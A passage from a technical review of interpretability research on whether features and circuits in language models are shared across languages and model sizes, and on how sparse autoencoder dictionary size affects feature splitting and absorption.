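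The first two swaps are the strongest evidence for a shared role, because features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. However, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and at that strength features may have effects they don't normally have. English also has a privileged position in the model. The "large" features act more directly on English words, while other languages rely more on additional language-specific features.

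*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym study on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using 54 prompts in nine languages. It also found separate neurons for language and concept, so the learned dictionary probably did not create the separation.

### Measuring overlap between languages

The claim about model size comes from a different experiment. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each text. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated

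overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

If 100 features are active in each text and 50 of them are active in both, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. As a baseline, the researchers also calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when one of the languages was Chinese, which uses a different script from the other two. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model, and concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale.

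This is a little surprising, because sharing features saves space, and small models have less of it. One possible explanation is that using shared features takes more steps. The model has to convert words from each language into a common form, process that form, and convert the result back, which may need more layers than a small model has available.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the overlap also rises with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply activate more features unrelated to meaning, so the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. The last sentences usually had more overlap than the first, even though they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had less overlap than the first. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as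 it processes more text.

### Whether size explains the difference

Haiku and the smaller model may differ in training data and ability as well as size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) shows how much overlap can vary between models of similar size. Bogdanov and Huang had five models solve school mathematics problems in six languages and kept the problems that a model got right in all six. They then trained a separate dictionary for each layer they studied, with 128 features active at a time, and counted how many of those 128 features a pair of languages shared.

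| Model | Parameters | Active features shared, range across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13–51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |

The two Qwen models are much alike, while the three models with about 4 billion parameters cover almost the whole range. In this sample, model family matters far more than size. But the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters is modest, and a larger increase might still have an effect.

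High overlap in active features doesn't necessarily reflect shared meaning. In Gemma, about 90% of active features were shared even between different problems, so these comparisons need a baseline of unrelated text.

Overlap also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of dictionaries with an added objective that rewarded similar features for texts about the same problem. In layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the shared proportion from 18% to 45%. Anthropic's dictionaries had no such objective, but the result shows that changing the dictionary can greatly increase the overlap even when the model stays the same.

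Features that activate in two languages may not do the same job in both. Bogdanov and Huang tested this by replacing the values of shared features in one language with their values from another and measuring how much the model's next prediction changed. The second set of dictionaries made the languages look more similar in nearly every layer, but it reduced the change per shared feature in only 7 of the 17 layers studied in Llama and none of the 16 in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues' swaps are therefore better evidence of a shared role than the overlap is, but they cover only Haiku, so they can't show what changed with size.

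### What training data changes

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) kept the size of their models constant and changed the mixture of languages. They trained 12-layer models with 178 million parameters on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then gave each feature a multilingual score:

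score = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ / log 5

Here *p*ₗ is the share of the feature's activity in language *l*. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In every mixture, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The same happened in a model trained without any English. Shared middle layers therefore do not require a dominant language or a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

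Harrasse and colleagues did not find the pattern in 4-layer models with 68 million parameters, which they take as a sign that it appears only above a minimum model size. This fits the idea that a general role takes more steps. But they trained the smaller models on translated short stories instead of web text, so the difference could also come from the data.

Models trained on very different mixtures of languages can also share features between languages to a similar degree. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8B, which learned mainly from English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as gender or number, they trained a classifier on the model's activations and found the 32 features that influenced the classifier most. Languages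 had up to about 21 of these 32 features in common, and the overlap was largely similar in the two models.

Later training can change how many neurons a model shares across languages, even if its size stays the same. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found that training a model to perform more consistently across languages reduced the number of neurons specific to one language and increased the number shared by several. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), newer models have a larger proportion of shared neurons, and this proportion generally rises with multilingual ability. Haiku may therefore share more features because it is better at French and Chinese, whether or not its size is the reason it is better.

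*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) looked for attention heads that represent the output language in models from one family with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It found that the heads for different languages overlapped substantially at all three sizes. French overlapped less than the others, possibly because the models were trained on so much French that they developed partly separate heads for it.

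*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features to compare English sentences with Russian paraphrases. In Gemma-3-27B, the average overlap was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The general pattern also held in the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, so features shared across languages are already common at 1 billion parameters.

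To test the effect of size directly, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same multilingual text, with comparable feature dictionaries, and repeat the antonym swaps in each. If size leads to abstraction, features from an English prompt should work in French and Chinese in the larger models but fail in the smaller ones, even on questions that the smaller models answer correctly in all three languages.

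### Ambiguous words in two Pythia models

*Start Making Sense(s)* provides a second possible case of abstraction, this time in attention heads. Rivière and Trott studied how Pythia models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's representations of the word in two sentences, then tested how well it explained people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Distances in Pythia-14M explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and those in Pythia-410M explained 52%.

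The researchers looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, the cue. In the original sentences, the cue always came immediately before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would look like a specialist. They therefore changed the sentences:

| Change | Example | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words between cue and noun | "friendly sort of lamb" | Head 3.1 still attended to the cue, but head 3.2 attended mainly to "of" | Several heads still attended to the cue, including 1.7 and 1.14 |
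| Verb or noun as the cue | "He swung the bat", "The pond was drained" | Almost entirely different heads for verbs and nouns | Some heads attended to both, including 1.7 and 1.14 |

Rivière and Trott speculate that the larger model's extra parameters allow more "functional abstraction". On this reading, the small model's heads do narrower jobs that happen to help with ambiguous words, while some heads in the larger model have the general role of finding the cue.

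They then ablated the most promising heads by setting only their query and key weights to zero. Compared with ablating other heads in the same layers, this lowered the proportion of explained variation by 0.03 in the 14M model and 0.001 in the 410M model, a roughly 30-fold difference. The 14M figure appears to be for the best layer, where the 410M model showed no systematic effect, and the 410M figure is an average over all layers.

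The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so another explanation is that other heads may do the same job. Both explanations could be true, since several heads could each perform the general role.

The 30-fold difference is also weaker evidence of overlap than it seems. The researchers ablated two heads in the 14M model, or 8.3% of its heads, but six in the 410M model, or only 1.6%. They also chose the heads differently. In the 14M model, they picked heads whose attention developed in step with performance on the original sentences. In the 410M model, they picked heads that did well across all the tests. They measured the effect of ablation only on the original sentences, for which these heads may not be the most important.

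The evidence for a general role has a similar weakness. With 16 times as many heads to search, researchers are more likely to find one that attends to the cue in every kind of sentence. Rivière and Trott studied nine more training runs of Pythia-14M. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest. But they didn't test those runs on the changed sentences, so they can't rule out that some 14M models have a general head too.

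### Abstraction or packing

The test that distinguishes abstraction from packing suggests that Haiku's antonym features are an abstraction. Their inputs have the same relation between words regardless of language, and replacing the operation had the predicted effect in all three languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single feature while Llama-3-8B was translating, to switch the tense, number or gender of the result. This often worked, and it rarely changed the other grammatical concepts they measured. We would expect more of these side effects if the feature combined several unrelated grammatical roles.

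How much languages share a mechanism also seems to depend on the grammatical operations they require. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. Pairs of languages whose verbs visibly agree with their subjects relied on more similar attention heads than pairs that included a language without such agreement. Heads that handle agreement across languages would produce this pattern, although the sharing was only partial.

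A feature can still be less general than it looks. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the content. These features failed to respond up to four times as often when the sentence was put into Serbian as when it was reworded in English. They also failed more often when the same Serbian words were written in Cyrillic rather than Latin script.

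If abstraction came with size, the smaller model would also need to have several narrow features where Haiku has one. Its lower overlap is consistent with that, but the smaller model could equally lack some of the features in Chinese or French.

The evidence for abstraction is weaker for the heads in Pythia-410M, because only their attention suggests that they work across different sentences. Each head has 64 dimensions, compared with 32 in Pythia-14M, so it has more room for separate rules for adjectives, verbs and nouns. The heads may also attend to the modifier of any noun, even an unambiguous one, as in "marinated pork". That role would also be general, but it would be different from resolving ambiguity.

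Researchers could test whether a head has one general role or several separate rules by removing the directions in its queries and keys that make it attend to adjectives. If the head also stopped attending to verbs that settle a noun's meaning, it would probably be using one rule for both. If it still attended to those verbs, the rules would be separate, and the larger model would have packed into one head the rules that the smaller model divides among several heads.

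## Does the model split, or the measuring tool?

Much of the evidence about features, including the overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, comes from learned dictionaries whose size the researcher chooses. For the same model, a larger dictionary can have several entries where a smaller one has one. Matching neurons directly avoids this problem, but it can miss features spread over many neurons.

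### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* from a model and describes it as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary. It first calculates how active each entry *i* is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then rebuilds the vector from the entries' directions *d*ᵢ, each of length 1, and a constant vector *b*:

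*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which keeps most entries at zero for any given input. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active entries. The researcher sets the number of entries and either λ or *k*.

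Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of different sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. In the dictionary with 512 entries, one entry responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 entries, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. The researchers call this *feature splitting*. Of the three entries, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most, they found readable (ASCII) text.

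The finer entries reflect a real distinction. The digit entry gives much less support to another digit as the next token, which makes sense because two adjacent digits would usually form a single token. But the transformer already made this distinction when the dictionary had only 512 entries. Feature splitting is a difference between two dictionaries for the same model, so it does not by itself show specialisation, which is a difference between two models.

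Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely. In their own results, however, entries for mathematics and physics both split and merged as the dictionary grew, so they did not form a simple branching tree.

### What larger dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the additional entries in larger dictionaries contain new information. The researchers used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an inserted entry lowers the reconstruction error, it adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is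 now counted twice.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified each entry in the larger dictionary by comparing its direction with those in the smaller one. They counted an entry as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Otherwise they treated it as a version of one or more old entries and replaced those entries with it. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. On text that activates one of these, which responds to "make sure", the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

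Some of the swapped entries were finer versions of a single old entry, as with base64. Others resembled several old entries at once, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six entries can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine entries, one for each combination, can do it with a single active entry. The sparsity penalty therefore favours an entry for "blue square", although it adds no information.

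To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 entries in one dictionary. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 parts. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the entries of a 3,072-entry dictionary trained directly on the model.

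If dictionaries revealed a model's true units, one of them should be unique and complete, with entries that can't be broken down further. The smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the larger ones contain entries that can be broken into parts. Leask and colleagues therefore doubt that any single size gives the true units, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

The evidence of incompleteness is stronger than the evidence that entries are made of smaller parts. The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the entries' directions, and a direction that resembles a sum of others may still work as one unit. For example, GPT-2 might use its Einstein direction to recall facts that don't follow from "scientist" and "German".

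Even very large dictionaries miss some concepts the model can use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended heavily on how often it occurred in the text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working entries, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million of these.

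### Why sparse dictionaries break up hierarchies

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy under the loss above. One is that no entry may be active only when another entry is active. This rules out separate entries for dogs and labradors, since every labrador is a dog.

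To see why, suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a Labrador. The table compares the sparsity penalty, leaving out λ, for two dictionaries with two entries each.

| Input | Activation | Entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Entries (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, but the one on the right has a lower penalty. Its first entry is no longer active for labradors, so it now means "dog other than a labrador". Researchers call this *feature absorption*. For example, a real dictionary's entry for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short". If every breed has its own entry, the general entry for dogs is never active and disappears, which is *feature splitting*. In both cases, the model still has a separate direction for "dog".

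Features that can occur without each other behave differently. If (1, 0) stood for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", the dictionary on the right couldn't represent a red square, because it would have to subtract the first entry and activations can't be negative. Separate entries for "blue" and "square" are therefore stable when there are only two entries. But adding a third entry for blue squares would reduce the penalty on them from 2 to 1.41. Dorrell shows that, with enough entries, there is an optimal solution that gives every data point its own entry, though points that lie in the same direction from *b* can share one.

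Dorrell checked 3,700 dictionary entries for GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke the condition when tested on the kind of text used to train the dictionary. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. These results fit the theory, but the theory describes ideal dictionaries and ignores the limits of a real encoder.

The loss can't show when splitting has gone too far. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a random 1,000-entry dictionary had a lower loss than the best possible two-entry dictionary.

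### Entries that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of true units. They assume that every activation is a sum of a limited number of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Many entries in a small dictionary should then persist in all larger ones, and general entries that vanish at medium sizes should eventually return.

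They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in each of the five larger ones.

They also found a general entry that vanished as the dictionary grew, then returned at the largest sizes. In a 512-entry dictionary, one entry responded to 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab" and 88% of those with "ap", so it worked as an entry for "a". In the 2,048-entry dictionary, the closest equivalent responded to only 24% and 34%, and other entries responded to the rest. One of these combined the direction for "ab" with part of the direction for "a", much like the labrador entry in the example.

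Peng and colleagues suspect that the general entry vanished because too few entries could be active at once. Their smallest dictionaries allowed 32 active entries and their largest 128. When they allowed more active entries in the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. This is compatible with Dorrell's theory, which assumes a penalty on all activity. Under such a penalty, describing a labrador with two entries always incurs a larger penalty than using one, whereas a limit has no effect until it is reached.

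The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so the (0.71, 0.71) entry for labradors would count as a match for the original entry for dogs, with a similarity of 0.71. Leask and colleagues used the same threshold in GPT-2 to identify possible finer versions of old entries, so the same pair of entries may be classified as persistence in one study and splitting in the other. Comparing when entries are active is a better test. By that measure, about 60% of entries persisted in one model and 66% in the other. Many entries are stable, but a substantial minority are not, and the results may not carry over to the inner layers of models that generate text.

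### Comparing models of different sizes

Giving a small model and a large one dictionaries of the same size can make features appear to merge as models grow. Suppose the small model has 10,000 features, the large one has 100,000, and each gets a dictionary with 30,000 entries. The small model's dictionary has entries to spare for subtypes and combinations. The large model's dictionary has too few, so it leaves out rare features and merges some that tend to occur together, an effect Shi and colleagues call hedging.

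Peng and colleagues give a real example of such a merger. In a 4,096-entry dictionary, one entry responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. In the 131,072-entry dictionary for the same model, each of these has its own entry. If the larger dictionary came from a larger model, the difference would look like a packed unit splitting into specialised ones.

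Scaling the dictionary with the model's width, for example by using eight entries per neuron, creates the opposite risk. Features may split more finely in the larger model even if both models represent them the same way. Choosing the right ratio would require knowing how many features each model has, which the comparison is partly meant to find out.

Using dictionaries of equal size can also hide a real difference between models. If the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found applies to other models, two such dictionaries trained on the same text will capture features down to about the same frequency and miss rarer features that only the larger model has retained.

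Matching dictionaries by reconstruction error would be better than matching them by size. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a model's performance remains when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, on a scale where replacing them with their mean scores 0%. A 16,384-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B scored 98%, and a 98,304-entry dictionary for GPT-2 small scored 97%. The two dictionaries were trained with different methods, but the comparison shows that dictionaries of the same size can capture very different proportions of what two models compute.

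Two dictionaries can have the same error and still divide features differently, so researchers also need a baseline from models of the same size. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries for two transformers that differed only in random seed. The median correlation between an entry in one dictionary and its best match in the other was 0.72. The poorer matches could reflect different features in the models or different splits in the dictionaries. Researchers would have to find larger differences than this between models of different sizes before attributing them to size.

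Repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes is another useful check. Karne compared how script, wording, language and meaning affect which entries are active in Gemma-3-27B. The trends across layers were nearly identical with about 262,000 entries and with 16,000. To test for specialisation, researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes for each model. The evidence for specialisation would be much stronger if, at every level of reconstruction error, the larger model had three entries where the smaller model had one.

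Researchers could also train one dictionary for several models, as *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did for four models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to represent the same concept in all four. The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explained.

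Using a shared dictionary removes differences in dictionary size, but training also rewards entries that can reconstruct one model's activations from another's, so the agreement between models comes partly from the training objective. The study also didn't compare models of different sizes, so we don't yet know whether a shared dictionary would reveal a split or hide it.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

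Circuits have a similar problem, even though finding them doesn't require a dictionary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and varied only how common the prompt words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model had to copy the target. The study tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. Three prompt sets for each combination of model and frequency condition gave 75 circuits. The search removed connections between heads and MLPs if doing so barely changed the output.

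Connections found for only one word-frequency condition were also useful in the others, even though the circuits looked specialised by frequency, especially in the larger models. In the 70M model, 74% of the circuit connections appeared in all five conditions, but in the 1.4B model only 27% did. When the researchers added the connections found for only one condition to these shared connections in the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points in that condition and by 73 points in the others.

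The shared core contained the familiar copying mechanism. It had a high concentration of previous token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the target word were in the core. Adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70M.

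Much of the apparent specialisation came from the search. When the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same frequency band, 68–73% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the 70M model, but only 21–27% did for the 1.4B model. Larger models probably have more alternative routes for the same computation, and the search keeps different ones each time.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected connections and corrupts the rest. A looser test, described in the study as standard practice, keeps everything that a selected head or MLP sends to later components. In the 1.4B model, the shared core got about 12% of answers right on the strict test and about 97% on the looser one. On the looser test, the core seems to be nearly the whole mechanism, which makes it hard to test whether the remaining connections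 are specialised.

Results on the two tests differed by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 in the 1.4B model. A fixed faithfulness threshold may therefore be easier to meet in larger models on the looser test, which would bias comparisons of circuit size.

To check that their method could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

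The study covers only one family of language models. Its method keeps or removes whole connections, so it cannot detect whether a head sends different features for rare and common words over the same connection.

### Causal effects and the number of units

One reply to these doubts is that causal effects are properties of the model. If removing a direction changes the model's answer, it does so whichever dictionary the direction came from. Bricken and colleagues also point out that training an autoencoder doesn't use its entries' effects on the model's output, so those effects provide an independent check.

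Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The entries whose removal had the largest effect represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, removing the California and Los Angeles entries had little effect. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked".

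*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports a broader test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Deng selected 100 entries per layer whose directions each pointed to a coherent group of output words, such as "frozen" and "ice". In 88–100% of cases, removing one of these entries changed the score of its main word more than removing a comparison entry of equal strength did.

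These effects are real, but they don't show how many units produce them. In the labrador example, removing the (0.71, 0.71) entry removes the information both that the animal is a dog and that it is a labrador. With the other dictionary, you have to remove two entries to do the same damage. So the number of entries with a causal effect still depends on the dictionary.

A better test of splitting would start from a difference between inputs. Researchers could patch activations from one kind of base64 string into another and compare the effects in both models to find out whether a larger model separates letters and digits where a smaller one doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did something similar with rare and common words. In every model above 70M, patching in activations from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts'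 words came from the same frequency band. This test doesn't require a dictionary or a circuit, but researchers have to guess in advance which distinction to test.

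## Carrying a finding from a small model to a large one

Suppose researchers have found the circuit behind an unwanted behaviour in a small model and want to switch the behaviour off in a large one. They rely on five premises:

1. Their description of the small model's circuit is correct.
2. The large model shows the same behaviour.
3. The large model uses the same algorithm.
4. They can match each role in the algorithm to particular units in the large model.
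5. Intervening on those units has the same effect as in the small model.

| Premise | Relations that would break it |
|---|---|
| Correct description | Duplication, if ablating one copy at a time shows no effect; packing, if the prompts reveal only one of a head's roles |
| Same behaviour | None directly, though abstraction can make the large model behave differently on inputs that nobody tested |
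| Same algorithm | Abstraction, if one general method replaces several narrow ones |
| Matching roles to units | Specialisation, duplication and superposition, since one unit in the small model may correspond to several in the large one |
| Same effect | Duplication, if other copies make up for the loss; packing and superposition, if the intervention damages other roles |

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones above it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But many claims need fewer premises. Researchers can say that a large model uses a certain algorithm without knowing which heads implement it, while an instruction to ablate a particular head requires all five.

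### Whether the small model's circuit is right

The connections shared across conditions are the best part of a circuit to carry over to a larger model, because repeated searches find them much more reliably than condition-specific ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that 82% of the connections shared by all five word-frequency conditions turned up in every search of Pythia-70M, compared with 57% in the 1.4B model. At every model size, only about 1% of the condition-specific connections turned up every time.

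*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that searching for a circuit across different kinds of prompts may also blend several mechanisms into one circuit, so it groups the prompts first. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit did not work on three-operand problems. If researchers carried a two-operand circuit to a larger model and it failed on three-operand problems, they might blame size for a failure that also occurs within a single model.

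### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

Sometimes the small model doesn't have the behaviour at all. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla models answer four-option multiple-choice questions. They scored each model both on choosing the right letter and on choosing the text of the right answer.

| Chinchilla model | Right letter | Right text |
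|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had learned some of the answers to the multiple-choice questions but couldn't output the matching letters. The researchers suspect that this is because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network to learn. Since the 7B model couldn't do the task, it had no circuit to carry over, and they had to study the 70B model directly.

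The usual methods worked at this size. The researchers measured how much each of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. 32 heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Patching these 45 components together from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance.

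Working out what the heads compute was harder. Some "correct letter" heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. They depend on "content gatherer" heads, which read the text of the right answer. Merullo and colleagues described heads with a similar role in GPT-2 Medium's colours circuit, so this part of the algorithm appears in two models, one about 200 times larger than the other.

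Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although the model did poorly on those questions anyway. The heads may combine a general rule with one specific to the usual letters, which would be packing, or they may have a single general rule that works best on familiar labels.

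### What counts as the same mechanism

When both models show a behaviour, researchers still have to decide what would make their mechanisms "the same". Trott lists five kinds of correspondence in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*:

- Functional: the parts do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are at a similar depth, either in absolute terms or relative to the number of layers.
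- Relational: they connect to other parts in the same way, as induction heads do to previous token heads.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

A head's number within its layer isn't on the list, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that identifies heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M as "noun phrase heads". We would have no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this job even in a retrained copy of the model.

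Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary, but it is hard to establish in large models. Olsson and colleagues' evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning was mainly correlational in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. The two mechanisms are separate but correlated, so a correlation between induction heads and in-context learning in a large model may partly reflect the effect of function vector heads.

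Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on attention to the previous token. The study used nine training runs each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. At 16 points in training, it recorded the highest average score for previous-token attention among each model's heads. Nearly all the runs followed the same course, and a single curve fitted to all four sizes explained 95% of the variation. Scores rose earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak in larger models. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. Even among the Pythia-14M runs, they were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

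The higher peak is weak evidence that larger models have purer previous token heads, because the best of 384 heads would probably score higher than the best of 24 even if the typical head were the same in both models. The study measured only attention, so it can't show how many heads share the role.

Attention heads are difficult to match even between models of the same size. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures between 5 and 50 times each and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the best and worst layers was wider in deeper models. A poor match between a small model and a large one is therefore not enough to show that a role has split.

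Models of similar size from different families can also have components with the same roles at different depths. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by the components they use and found nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The components that all tasks share were in early layers in GPT-2 small but in middle to late layers in Pythia. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that two code models also had circuits for the same concepts but processed them at different depths.

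### Comparing numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* that depth was much more consistent within one model family. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six answered correctly at least 98% of the time. They then swapped the two numbers and patched in one head at a time from the original question. A head's score is the share of the original answer that it restored.

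| Model | Heads per layer | Leading heads | Relative depth | Three highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 17.1, 17.11 | 0.61 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 24.5, 24.7 | 0.67 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |

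In every Qwen model, the leading heads are between 61% and 67% of the way up the network. A claim such as "a head just past the middle writes the answer to the comparison" therefore carries over from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. A claim about the number of leading heads doesn't, because the two smaller models have two and the two larger ones have one, despite having more heads per layer. In the 3B model, head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 to one that promotes "No". The two heads may be specialised, but the researchers did not test this by ablating them separately and together.

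Connections between heads are also less consistent than the paper suggests. In the two smaller Qwen models, an earlier head feeds both leading heads, with effects between 0.10 and 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest reported connection into the leading head has an effect of 0.04, and the reported connections in Qwen3-4B are even weaker.

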